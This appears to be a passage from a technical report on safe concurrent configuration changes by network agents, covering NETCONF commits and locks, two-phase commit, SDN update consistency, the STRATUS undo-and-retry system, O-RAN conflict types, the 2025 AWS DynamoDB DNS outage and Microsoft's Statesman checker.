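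If the change stops all 8 Gbit/s between A and D, up to 8 × 600 = 4,800 gigabits fail to arrive in the ten minutes before the router reverts. A two-minute timer reduces this to 960 gigabits but leaves less time for tests, which may be a problem for a language-model agent that needs several rounds of queries.

The protection is also limited by what the agent tests. An agent that checks only its own connection will confirm a change that has disconnected every customer. If a new route works at 10:00 but is overloaded at the evening peak, the agent will have confirmed it hours earlier.

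### Two agents, one draft

The procedure is safe partly because the agent took the locks, which NETCONF does not require. All sessions normally share a single candidate datastore. *NETCONF and RESTCONF Private Candidate Datastores* (Cumming and Wills, 2026) describes a case in which client 1 edits item A in the shared candidate, client 2 edits item B, and client 2 then commits. Both edits take effect, although client 2 may not have known about the edit to A.

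The other client's edits may be half finished. Suppose the provisioning agent is writing a filter for a new customer and has entered the rule "block everything" but not yet the exceptions. The traffic agent then changes a route and commits. This commit also activates the unfinished filter, so the customer can't send anything. If the filter also governs management access, the agents have locked themselves out.

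Enns warns that a partly complete access list could take effect in this way if an agent locks the candidate but not the running configuration. Elsewhere, the same standard requires a device to refuse a commit while another session has locked either one, so a compliant device should prevent this, though locking both is still prudent.

Automatic reversion can do damage in the other direction, by removing good work:

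| Time | Event | Is customer 7 configured? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Traffic agent sends a confirmed commit with a ten-minute timer | No |
| 10:04 | Provisioning agent adds customer 7 directly to the running configuration; the router reports success | Yes |
| 10:10 | No confirmation has arrived, so the router restores the configuration from before 10:00 | No |

The provisioning agent received a success reply, so it has no reason to check again. Enns strongly recommends that agents using confirmed commits on a shared configuration lock it before the first edit. For full protection, the committing agent must hold the lock until its commit is confirmed or reverted, which can keep every other agent off the router for ten minutes.

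NETCONF's ordinary lock covers a whole configuration and is meant to be short-lived. If a language-model agent locks a router and then starts reading logs, it delays other agents with unrelated work. This is one reason researchers have also tried letting such agents work in parallel and checking for conflicts afterwards. If the agent crashes, the router releases the lock when the session ends and discards the uncommitted edits. If the agent hangs with its session open, someone else has to end the session.

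Smaller locks would help in principle. *Partial Lock RPC for NETCONF* (Lengyel and Bjorklund, 2009) lets an agent lock selected parts of the running configuration, but not of the candidate configuration. Cumming and Wills object that the agent must know which settings depend on each other, and that few devices implement partial locks.

### A separate draft for each agent

Cumming and Wills would instead give each session its own draft, called a private candidate, which starts as a full copy of the running configuration. When the agent commits, the device replays the agent's edits on top of the current running configuration and checks for conflicts. If there are none, the result takes effect. The unfinished filter in the earlier example would stay in the provisioning agent's draft.

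A conflict occurs when the agent and someone else have both changed the same item since the agent's draft began. In one of the proposal's examples, one session relabels a device's London link "San Francisco" in its draft, while another session deletes that link and commits the change. By default, the first session's commit fails and changes nothing. That session can then request that the device resolve the conflict in favour of the draft, which recreates the deleted link, or in favour of the running configuration, which discards the new label.

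Cumming and Wills start from a broader idea of conflict, which includes any case where a client might have wanted a different change had it started from a different configuration. Checking whether two commits change the same item catches only some of these conflicts. For example, an energy agent may put a link to sleep because of a route that another agent is about to change. Both commits would pass the check because the power setting and the route are different items, possibly on different routers.

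Private candidates do not protect customer 7 either, because when a timer expires, the device still reverts the running configuration, which all the agents share. If the session is still open, the device returns the agent's edits to the agent's private draft for correction. The agent still has to lock the running configuration while the timer runs to protect other agents' changes.

### Rejecting changes based on old information

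Private drafts prevent accidental commits, but an agent may also want to know whether the settings it read are still current. Lindblad (2025), in *Transaction ID Mechanism for NETCONF*, proposes that devices attach a tag to the configuration and, optionally, to individual parts of it. Each tag changes whenever anything it covers changes. In one example, a client reads a filter list tagged 4711 and includes that tag when it sends an edit. Someone else has changed the list in the meantime, so its tag is now 6912. The device rejects the edit and reports where the tags differ.

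The client holds no lock while it prepares its change, which suits an agent that takes minutes to decide. If the agent prepares the change in a candidate configuration, the device compares the tags when the agent commits.

Lindblad's tags cover configuration but not operational data such as traffic counts. A provisioning agent that admits a customer because 2 Gbit/s are free via C cannot attach a tag to that assumption. If the load rises before the commit, every tag still matches. Tags also would not have prevented the original problem between A and D, because all three agents acted on current readings.

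Both proposals are still drafts. The IETF working group adopted private candidates in 2023. The document has been in its final round of comments since February 2025 and was last revised on 24 August 2026. One reviewer suggested considering a model for checkpoints and recovery. Cumming and Wills (2026) ruled this out of scope in a July status report, *NETCONF/RESTCONF Private Candidates*, because it would make devices store more data and complicate both the document and the implementations.

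The latest revision of Lindblad's draft was published in October 2025 and expired in April 2026, after comments that called for another revision. Some manufacturers have their own, mutually incompatible transaction identifiers, and many devices offer private configuration drafts to command-line users. An agent that manages equipment from several manufacturers therefore cannot count on the same protection on every device.

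### Several routers and two-phase commit

A NETCONF commit covers one device. Returning the traffic between A and D to the path via B may require changes on both A and B, and a commit on A cannot guarantee that the change on B takes effect.

Databases spread over several machines commonly use two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator sends each participant its part of the transaction. Each participant checks that it can carry out its part, saves it so that a crash will not erase it, blocks competing changes and votes yes or no. In the second phase, the coordinator orders all participants to commit if they all voted yes. If any participant voted no or failed to answer, the coordinator orders them all to abandon the transaction.

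A participant that has voted yes can no longer decide on its own whether to commit. Suppose B votes yes and then loses contact with the coordinator. The coordinator may have ordered A to commit, or it may have abandoned the transaction because another router voted no. If B guesses, it may choose differently from A, so it keeps its old settings and continues to block other changes until it learns the decision.

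This is worse in a network than in most databases, because the change can break the path that carries the coordinator's decision. If A commits first and its new route cuts off B, the order to commit cannot reach B until someone repairs the route. Meanwhile, B rejects configuration changes that might be needed for the repair.

Skeen and Stonebraker proved in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* (1983) that when a network splits and messages are lost, no commit protocol can always let both sides finish without risking that one commits the change and the other aborts it.

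Two-phase commit requires every router to guarantee that it can apply a change before any router applies it, and NETCONF does not provide that guarantee. A router that has validated a candidate configuration may have checked only its syntax, and it discards the locked candidate if the session ends. A coordinator can approximate a joint transaction by sending every router a confirmed commit, which the router undoes unless it receives a confirmation before a timer expires. The coordinator then tests the whole network and confirms the change on every router. If the coordinator crashes before confirming any of them, all the routers return to their old settings.

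This method is weakest during the confirmations. Suppose the timers on A and B both expire at 10:10. The coordinator confirms A at 10:08 and then loses contact with B. At 10:10, B reverts while A keeps its new settings. B hasn't blocked, but the change is now in effect on only one of the two routers. The coordinator must either reverse A's change with a new commit or reach B and apply B's part again.

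### Harm on the way to a correct state

Routers do not all switch at the same instant, even when nothing fails. Suppose that after the false alarm, B's route to D runs through A and then C. The operator wants A to send its traffic to B and B to forward it directly to D. Both orders of switching end in the same configuration, but if A switches first, B sends A's packets back to A, and they circulate until the routers discard them. Switching B first causes no problem because B is not yet carrying the traffic.

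Every invariant has to hold in every state s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that the network passes through, so checking only the final configuration is not enough. When a coordinator sends changes to n routers without controlling the order, any combination of them may have switched at a given moment. That makes 2ⁿ states to check, which is four for two routers and 1,024 for ten. Bilal and colleagues regard installing a new configuration without temporary violations as the real challenge, beyond finding the configuration itself.

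Rollback has to meet the same condition, and automatic timers can violate it. Suppose B switches at 10:00 and A at 10:01, which is the safe order, and both have ten-minute timers. If no confirmation arrives, B reverts at 10:10 and sends packets for D back to A. A still sends them to B, so they loop until A reverts at 10:11. To avoid this, A must revert first. An eight-minute timer on A would ensure that, unless a lost session makes B revert early.

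Some intermediate states arise from hardware rather than from the order of commits. Suppose the sleeping links via B need 60 seconds to wake. An operator puts the wake command and the new route into one atomic commit, and the router accepts both at once. For the next minute, the router sends 8 Gbit/s into links that cannot yet carry traffic. If the senders keep up their rate, 8 × 60 = 480 gigabits, or 60 gigabytes, are lost. After that the network works as intended, so a test of the final state would pass.

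The atomic commit covered only the settings. A safe sequence wakes the links, waits until test packets cross them, and then moves the traffic. The new customer's 2 Gbit/s can stay on the path via C throughout.

### Two versions of the rules at once

Finding a safe order becomes laborious in a large network, and for some changes no safe order exists. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Abstractions for Network Update*, found a way around this for software-defined networks, in which a central controller installs forwarding rules in the switches. Their two-phase update works on packets and involves no voting:

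1. The controller installs the new rules inside the network next to the old ones. The new rules apply only to packets marked "version 2". No packet carries that mark yet, so traffic continues as before.
2. When all the new rules are in place, the controller tells the switches at the edge of the network to mark arriving packets "version 2".
3. The controller waits until the last packets with the old mark have left, and then deletes the old rules.

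Switches handle each packet entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones, a property Reitblatt and colleagues call per-packet consistency. They proved that any requirement on individual packets' paths that holds under both sets of rules also holds throughout the update. In the loop example, packets handled under the old rules travel A–C–D and those handled under the new rules travel A–B–D, regardless of which switch receives its instructions first.

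Rollback is also easy until the third step because the old rules are still in the switches, so the controller only has to make the edge switches apply the old mark again. Keeping the old rules means a switch may need memory for twice as many rules during the update.

The guarantee does not prevent overload, which depends on many packets together. Suppose one source sends 6 Gbit/s via B and another sends 6 Gbit/s via C, and an update swaps their paths. Each path can carry 10 Gbit/s, so the network has enough capacity before and after the update. If the source using B switches first, the path via C briefly has to carry 12 Gbit/s, even though every packet follows a consistent set of rules. The method also assumes that the new path works, so the controller would still have to wait for sleeping links to wake.

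Reitblatt and colleagues built a prototype and tested it with routing and multicast programs in emulated networks, where software imitates the switches. Ordinary routers that calculate their own routes lack these version marks, so an operator cannot apply the method to them directly.

### Earlier designs for several control programs

In the two-phase update, one controller makes one update at a time. *Software Transactional Networking* (Canini, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to several controllers that submit updates at once. Each update either commits and applies to all the packets it concerns, or aborts and affects none. The network handles packets as if the committed updates had arrived one after another, so the outcome is serializable.

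Every update in this design states which packets it covers and with what priority. If two updates cover some of the same packets with equal priority, they conflict, and the system rejects one of them. If the priorities differ, the higher-priority update applies to the packets they share. The energy agent's change would fall outside this check because it puts a link to sleep and isn't a rule about packets.

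The researchers supported the design with a formal model and proofs. In a 2015 follow-up, *A Distributed and Robust SDN Control Plane for Transactional Network Updates*, they showed that the controllers need only f + 2 version marks if up to f of them may crash. The results show that several controllers can make all-or-nothing updates under the model's assumptions, but not how often real control programs would conflict or how long updates would take.

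LegoSDN, described in *Isolating and Tolerating SDN Application Failures with LegoSDN* (Chandrasekaran, Tschaen and Benson, 2016), is closer to a working recovery system. It runs each control program separately, so one crash does not bring down the controller or the other programs. Before a program handles an event, such as the failure of a link, LegoSDN saves a checkpoint of the program. It treats all the rule changes the program makes in response as one transaction and logs the inverse of each change.

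If the program crashes halfway through handling an event, LegoSDN undoes that event's changes to the switches and restores the program from its checkpoint. Handling the same event again might cause the same crash, so LegoSDN can skip the event or replace it with an equivalent one. When LegoSDN restores a deleted rule, the switch restarts the rule's packet counter from zero, so LegoSDN saves the old count and adds it to later readings.

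The team built LegoSDN on an existing controller, FloodLight, and deliberately made control programs fail. The programs recovered without restarting the whole controller. This is direct evidence that software can undo a program's unfinished network changes, though it comes from conventional programs in a test environment.

The tests covered programs that fail, but no agent failed between A and D. Even accurately reversing the traffic agent's change would send traffic into sleeping links.

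## Undo and retry when only one agent may write at a time

LegoSDN undoes a control program's changes when the program crashes. But an agent can also finish normally and leave the system worse than before, so deciding when to undo also requires measuring whether the change helped. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that makes this measurement while repairing cloud services.

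STRATUS works on clusters, groups of machines that run programs together. Software called Kubernetes manages these clusters. It starts programs, keeps the requested number of copies running and directs requests to them. STRATUS has four agents. A detection agent notices failures in logs and other telemetry, and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it makes matters worse. Ordinary program code, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

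### Measuring how bad a failure is

To compare the cluster before and after a repair, Chen and colleagues give each state s a severity score:

µ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

|A| is the number of active alerts. |V| is the number of violated service-level agreements, which are promises to customers about matters such as response time. |L| is the number of unhealthy machines, a measure of lost capacity. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each kind of trouble counts. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

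Suppose an operator gives alerts a weight of 1, violated agreements a weight of 3 and unhealthy machines a weight of 2. A cluster with four alerts, three violated agreements and one unhealthy machine then has a severity of 1 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 15.

### Commit or undo

The mitigation agent makes each repair as a transaction:

1. It records the current state as a checkpoint.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, one after another. No other STRATUS agent may change anything in the meantime.
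3. It compares the severity with the severity at the checkpoint. If the new score is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

If the failure persists, the mitigation agent can retry with another plan up to nine times. Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression, which means that between transactions, the severity is never higher than it was when the detection agent first noticed the failure.

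In one example, the agent stops all copies of a program, installs a new version and starts three copies again. The new version is faulty, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because severity is now higher than it was at the start, the undo agent reverses everything and severity returns to 15.

The rule compares only the start and end of a transaction, so it allows temporary harm. It must allow this because stopping a program to replace it usually makes things worse for a moment. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate scores hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers still feel the effects. The rule is weaker than requiring every invariant to hold in every intermediate state.

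The agent records the checkpoint during a failure, so undoing a repair brings back the original failure, not a known good state. Undoing still helps because the next attempt has to deal only with that failure, and not also with what the last attempt left behind.

### Why severity cannot exceed its starting value

The proof uses induction, showing that the guarantee holds at the start and that no permitted step can break it. Let b be the severity of the failure when the detection agent notices it.

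- At the start, severity equals b, so it is not above b.
- Now take any later moment between transactions, and suppose severity is at most b. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same, and so does the severity.
- If the mitigation agent completes a transaction and commits it, the rule ensures that the new severity is no higher than the old one, which was at most b.
- If the undo agent reverses the transaction, the old state returns, and its severity was at most b.

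Each possible step therefore leaves severity at or below b, however many steps follow.

The proof does not show that the agents will repair the failure, because severity could stay at b through all nine retries. The rule also permits a commit when severity is unchanged, so an agent may keep a change that did nothing useful.

### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs small applications, such as a hotel booking site, on a live cluster and injects faults into them. Thirteen of its problems require a repair. The team ran the full system and two reduced versions, all using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

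| Version | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, and retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt did. The full system retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems, so it relied heavily on undo.

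Thirteen problems are a small sample, and they cover only nine kinds of fault. Three are variants of the same fault, a service that forwards requests to the wrong port. STRATUS repaired all three, and they were the closest the test came to a network fault, but none of the 13 problems involved a router or other network device. The share of problems STRATUS solved also fell from 69.2% at a model temperature of zero to 51.3% at 0.2 and 33.3% at 0.8.

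On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems with or without undo, and two when it had only one attempt. In eight of the problems, the agent could clear the alert by restarting the failed programs, because the benchmark did not inject the fault into the new copies. Kubernetes replaces stopped copies automatically, so these attempts left little to undo. On a live system, a restart would not cure a persistent fault such as a wrong setting or a defective disk. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of STRATUS's developers, cites these problems as a flaw in the benchmark.

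Together, the two benchmarks suggest that undo matters most when failed repairs leave damage behind. It is unclear whether undo helps newer models as much. On Clark and colleagues' own benchmark, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the general coding agent Claude Code repaired 75.6% with the same model. However, Clark and colleagues did not test STRATUS without undo. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, found that the evidence for undo and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

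### Exact undo

The proof assumes that the undo agent restores the checkpoint exactly. To make this possible, STRATUS keeps a stack in which each entry holds a command that changed an object and the object's state before the change. The undo agent works through the entries from newest to oldest, without choosing which changes to reverse.

Kubernetes suits this method because operators describe the state they want, such as three copies of a program, and the software works towards it. Restoring an old description often brings back the old state. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

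If an agent stops all three copies of a program and then undoes the change by starting three new ones, any data the old copies held only in memory is lost, and customers' requests fail while nothing is running. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications have their own state or interact with outside systems. Routers pose the same problem because their routes depend partly on neighbouring routers.

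The guarantee could hold under a weaker assumption than exact undo. The proof requires only that severity after an undo be no higher than at the checkpoint, even if the two states differ in other ways, and an operator can measure this. If a repair raises severity from 15 to 30 and the undo lowers it only to 17, the undo has failed, and the system should call a person. The rule as Chen and colleagues state it does not include measuring severity again after an undo, because it assumes that undo is exact.

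The undo agent also needs a working connection, so it cannot reverse a change that has cut off management access, whereas a router's confirmed-commit timer can.

### A limit on the length of a transaction

The limit of 20 commands restricts how much the undo agent may have to reverse. It also restricts how long other agents must wait, but only indirectly, because it sets no maximum time. At the average pace in the AIOpsLab tests, 20 steps take roughly five minutes, much of it spent waiting for the language model.

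Some commands can also hang because they open an interactive session and wait for input that an agent may never supply. A hung agent would keep the other agents from writing. STRATUS blocks such commands. Without its restrictions, 10.5% of the commands in the GPT-4o version would have hung.

Chen and colleagues chose a limit of 20 after trying several others. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems in three steps and 54% in ten, and the gains levelled off after about 15. They limited the total number of steps and included problems that needed only detection or diagnosis, so the results are only a rough guide to how long a repair transaction should be. A network operator would probably want a time limit as well.

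### Harm that the score misses

The rule can undo only harm that appears in the score. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. All its copies appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS caught this because it sends test requests as well as checking the cluster's own health reports. It then installed the right file, and all 120 requests in the next test succeeded.

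Some faults are dormant and affect neither health reports nor requests. In an experiment in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two agents left a cluster with a trial release based on a faulty version of a program. No copies of the release were running yet, so nothing raised an alarm. The fault would have appeared only when the next release sent customers' traffic to it.

The three agents between A and D show how such harm can build up. Suppose each agent works alone, in a transaction that follows the severity rule. The traffic agent moves traffic to the path via C and commits the change, because it violates no agreement and disables no machine. A sleeping link is not a fault, so the energy agent commits too. The provisioning agent also commits if no burst of traffic arrives before it reads the score. By the time customers complain, all three transactions are closed, and the rule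 provides no way to reopen them.

The operator could have caught the problem earlier by adding a term to the severity score that counts broken invariants, including the requirement that either path can take over from the other. The energy agent's change would then have raised the score, and the undo agent would have woken the links again.

A weighted sum can still let other improvements outweigh a broken invariant. If a broken invariant adds 4 and the same change clears five alerts worth 1 each, severity falls by 1 and the change stays. It is safer to check invariants separately and undo any change that breaks one, regardless of the rest of the score.

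### Why a second writer confuses the score

Chen and colleagues state that transactional no-regression assumes there are no concurrent writers and has no means of controlling them. If two agents make changes at the same time, each sees their combined effect on severity and may mistake it for its own. Suppose agent 1 makes a change and measures severity before and after, while agent 2 changes something else:

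| Case | Before | Agent 1's effect | Agent 2's effect | After | Decision on agent 1's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does harm | 15 | +3 | −5 | 13 | Commit |
| Agent 1 helps | 15 | −2 | +5 | 18 | Undo |

In the first case, the rule keeps a harmful change because 13 is less than 15, although severity would have been 10 without that change. In the second case, the rule undoes a useful change, and severity rises from 18 to 20. The arithmetic assumes that the two effects add up. In a real network, one change can also alter the effect of the other, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

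Letting only one agent write at a time removes this source of error, but outside events can cause the same confusion. If load falls at night and clears violations worth 5, an agent that has just added 3 to severity will still see an improvement. If a machine happens to break during a good repair, the agent will undo the repair. The proof assumes that only the agents' commands change the state, so on a live system severity can rise above b even if every agent behaves perfectly.

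A partial remedy is to compare two groups at the same time instead of one system at two different times. Google's *Canarying Releases*, for example, uses the rest of the service as the control in a canary trial. A fall in load then affects both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the change. This works well for a service with many identical copies, but it is harder to apply to a link that carries all the traffic between A and D.

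In STRATUS, the program that schedules the agents enforces the one-writer rule, so the rule covers only STRATUS's own agents. If an operator buys two repair systems from different suppliers and each allows one writer, the network has two writers. A NETCONF lock gives stronger protection against this because the router itself enforces it.

### What serial writing gains and costs

Serial writing, in which agents take turns, makes recovery much simpler. No other agent has changed anything since the checkpoint, so restoring it cannot erase another agent's work the way the router's timer erased customer 7. The undo agent can reverse changes from newest to oldest without working out which ones depend on others. The designers also don't need a way to detect conflicts between unfinished transactions, which is why the proof is so short.

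The main drawback of letting only one agent write at a time is delay. Lyu and colleagues measured it by running pairs of agents on ten combinations of tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a Kubernetes cluster. They chose tasks that would interfere with each other and ran each combination ten times. Running both agents at once without coordination was about 1.5 times as fast as running them in turn, rather than twice as fast, because each pair finished only when the slower agent did. But only 13% of the uncoordinated runs ended in a state that the agents could have reached by taking turns.

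For tasks that conflict this badly, waiting is better. Most tasks in a large network probably conflict less, so agents may wait for no benefit. The delay also grows with the number of agents. If n agents arrive together and each needs t minutes, the last one waits (n − 1) × t minutes, which is 45 minutes for ten agents that need five minutes each. If a link fails during that time, the traffic agent may be unable to move the traffic until its turn comes.

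Smaller locks would let unrelated work continue. But language-model agents tend to read widely before they act, so they may lock many items for minutes. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a standard database locking method was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, which is one reason they designed a protocol for simultaneous writers.

An xApp that moves phones between radio cells may have to act within a second, so it cannot queue behind a five-minute repair. An operator could exempt such fast programs and make only the slower agents take turns. But the xApp's changes would then affect the severity score during every repair, and the repairing agent could again mistake their effects for those of its own changes.

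## How agents acting at once interfere with each other

An operator who lets xApps keep running during a repair needs to know how their changes can interfere with the repair and with each other. Radio engineers have studied this problem since the early 2010s, first among programs from one manufacturer and now among xApps and rApps from competing suppliers. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026) review 106 papers on it in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*. A conflict here occurs when one agent's change counteracts another's change or makes the assumption behind it false.

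### Four types of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications for open radio networks, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. Its reports on rApps add temporal conflicts.

In a direct conflict, two agents set the same parameter to different values. Each radio cell has a handover offset, which controls how readily phones leave it for a neighbouring cell. A load-balancing xApp lowers the offset so that phones leave a crowded cell sooner, while a mobility xApp raises it because phones are switching too early. Each new instruction overwrites the last, and the xApp that sent the earlier one gets no notice. It detects no improvement and resends its instruction, so the setting can go back and forth indefinitely.

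In an indirect conflict, agents change different parameters that affect the same measure. Tilting an antenna and changing the handover offset both move the boundary at which phones switch cells. If one xApp adjusts the tilt while another adjusts the offset, more handovers may fail.

In an implicit conflict, one agent worsens a metric that another agent manages, although nobody has recorded a link between them. For example, an energy-saving xApp might switch off one of a cell's frequency channels. This reduces the cell's capacity, so throughput falls, but the xApp responsible for service quality has no indication of why.

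In a temporal conflict, an agent acts before the network has settled after an earlier action. Suppose a load-balancing rApp changes the handover settings at 10:00, and phones take two minutes to move to the neighbouring cell. At 10:01, an energy-saving rApp detects that this cell is nearly empty and reduces its capacity, just before the phones arrive. Wadud and colleagues treat bad timing as a condition that can bring out a direct, indirect or implicit conflict, rather than as a separate type.

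The same types of conflict apply outside radio. Between A and D, the traffic agent changed a route and the energy agent changed the power setting of some links, and together they removed the spare path. That conflict is indirect if someone had recorded that routes and power settings both affect spare capacity, and implicit otherwise.

*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) reports that unresolved conflicts often appear as oscillation, and recommends limiting how fast and how far agents may change a setting. Another remedy is hysteresis, a margin that a measurement must cross before an agent reverses its last action. Programs (xApps) that are harmless alone can do a lot of damage together. In *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) cite tests of two xApps, one that raises throughput and one that saves energy, in which throughput halved once their decisions began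 to oscillate.

### What a controller can detect before an action

A controller can detect a direct conflict by comparing instructions before it passes them on. To detect an indirect conflict in advance, it also needs a list of which parameters affect which measures. Implicit conflicts are by definition missing from that list, so a controller can detect them only after measurements have worsened. It can prevent temporal conflicts by logging every change and holding back related ones until the network has settled, but it has to know which settings are related and how long settling takes.

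Detection after the fact usually starts when a measurement misses its target, and the controller then searches a log of recently changed parameters for the cause. The search is difficult because a change in transmission power may cause failed handovers seconds later, and because there are many possible combinations. A modern cell can have more than 2,000 adjustable parameters, and Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 xApps sharing only five of them produce about 20² × 5² = 10,000 possible collisions to check in every control interval.

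If a controller catches a conflict in advance, there is nothing to roll back. After an implicit conflict, the agents' changes remain in the network, and the operator has to work out from the log which ones to reverse.

### Two programs and an empty DNS record

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a conflict between two copies of the same program disrupted cloud services in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. Its DNS records point programs to load balancers, the machines that distribute requests among servers.

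AWS adds and removes load balancers all the time, so it automated updates to their DNS records. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each DynamoDB address and the share of traffic each balancer should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, run independently in separate parts of the region so that updates can continue if one fails. Each copy checks for new plans and writes them into Route 53, AWS's DNS service.

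The failure took five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began updating the addresses one by one. It met unusually long delays and had to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
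4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every network address from the DNS record.

From 23:48 Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in the region got no usable answer and could not open new connections.

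The Enactors used transactions, so no address ever had a mixture of two plans. But they checked the plan's age before the transactions rather than within them. If the delayed Enactor had compared the plans again as part of each write, it would have rejected its own old plan. The tags that Lindblad proposes for NETCONF provide this kind of check. The clean-up also assumed that a plan so old could not be in use, and deleted it without checking.

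The automation could not repair the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. Running three Enactors protects against the failure of one, but all three depended on the same damaged shared state.

Engineers had to restore the record by hand. By 00:38 they had traced the outage to DNS, and by 01:15 temporary measures had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the DNS information by 02:25. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as the old DNS answers expired from caches.

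### The failures that followed

Correcting the record did not return the region to its earlier state, because other systems had changed while the database was unreachable. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a management program that holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

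At 02:25, the program began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 04:14, after trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease again by 05:28.

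By then a backlog of network settings for new virtual machines had built up, so some of these machines started without a working connection. The system that checks the health of load balancers tested them before their settings had arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, and automation kept removing healthy equipment from DNS and putting it back. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 09:36. New virtual machines were getting their settings at normal speed by 10:36, and EC2 had fully recovered by 13:50. AWS dates the end of the event to 14:20, more than 14 hours after it began, although the faulty DNS information had lasted only 2 hours and 37 minutes.

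AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

The Planner and Enactors were conventional automation, not language-model agents. The outage shows that agents can interfere with each other even when they share a goal, since the two Enactors were copies of one program doing the same job. Any agent that checks something, waits and then writes can act on outdated information. A language-model agent may spend minutes between reading and writing, which leaves more time for the check to become outdated. But the outage doesn't show how often language-model agents would make this mistake, or whether they would have repaired the damage better or worse than AWS's engineers. Direct evidence that such agents interfere with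 each other comes from small experiments, such as the one in which two agents left a faulty trial release on a cluster.

### Statesman: checking changes before they reach the network

A network operator can prevent such races by barring agents from writing to devices. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes Microsoft's Statesman, in which programs propose changes and a central checker decides which ones to make. Microsoft ran it in ten data centres.

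Suppose two switches connect a group of servers to the rest of a data centre. An upgrade program tries to take switch B out of service to install new software, while another program tries to shut down switch A because A is corrupting packets. Either change is safe alone because the other switch can carry the traffic, but together they cut off the servers.

Statesman keeps three views of the network. The observed state is the latest picture of the actual network. A proposed state contains the changes that one program wants. The target state combines all the changes that Statesman has accepted. A change goes through these steps:

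1. A program reads the observed state and writes a proposed state.
2. The checker removes any part of the proposal that is no longer possible, for example because a link has since gone down.
3. It compares the rest with the target state. If they conflict, the newer proposal wins or, where the operator has chosen to use locks, the program with the higher-priority lock on that switch or link wins.
4. It adds the proposal to the target in a model of the network and tests the invariants. If one fails, the checker rejects the proposal and records the reason, so that the program can try something else.
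5. A separate program, the updater, sends the devices whatever commands are needed to turn the observed state into the target state.

Statesman can also detect indirect conflicts in advance because it has a model of how settings depend on each other. For example, a switch needs power to run software, and working software to route traffic. If one program proposes sending traffic through a switch while another proposes upgrading it, Statesman detects the conflict even though the proposals name different settings.

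Microsoft used two invariants. Every rack of servers had to stay connected to the other racks and to the outside, and 99% of pairs of racks had to keep at least half their normal capacity. In one data centre, the upgrade program was working through groups of four switches, two at a time, when another program shut down a faulty link in the fourth group, which the upgrade had not yet reached. Statesman rejected proposals that would have reduced capacity below half, so the upgrade slowed down for that group and then resumed its normal pace, without either program needing information about the other.

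These two invariants would not have prevented the trouble between A and D. Putting the links via B to sleep keeps A and D connected and leaves 10 Gbit/s, exactly half of the two paths' combined capacity, so a checker with Microsoft's rules would accept the energy agent's proposal. To reject it, the checker would also need the invariant that either path can take over from the other.

In a network managed by Statesman, a rollback lasts only if the operator changes the target state. In one case, engineers took an upgraded switch out of service, reset it to its factory software and put it back. Statesman detected that the software differed from the target and installed the upgrade again. That was the right result in this case, but Statesman would also restore a bad change that an engineer had removed directly from a device.

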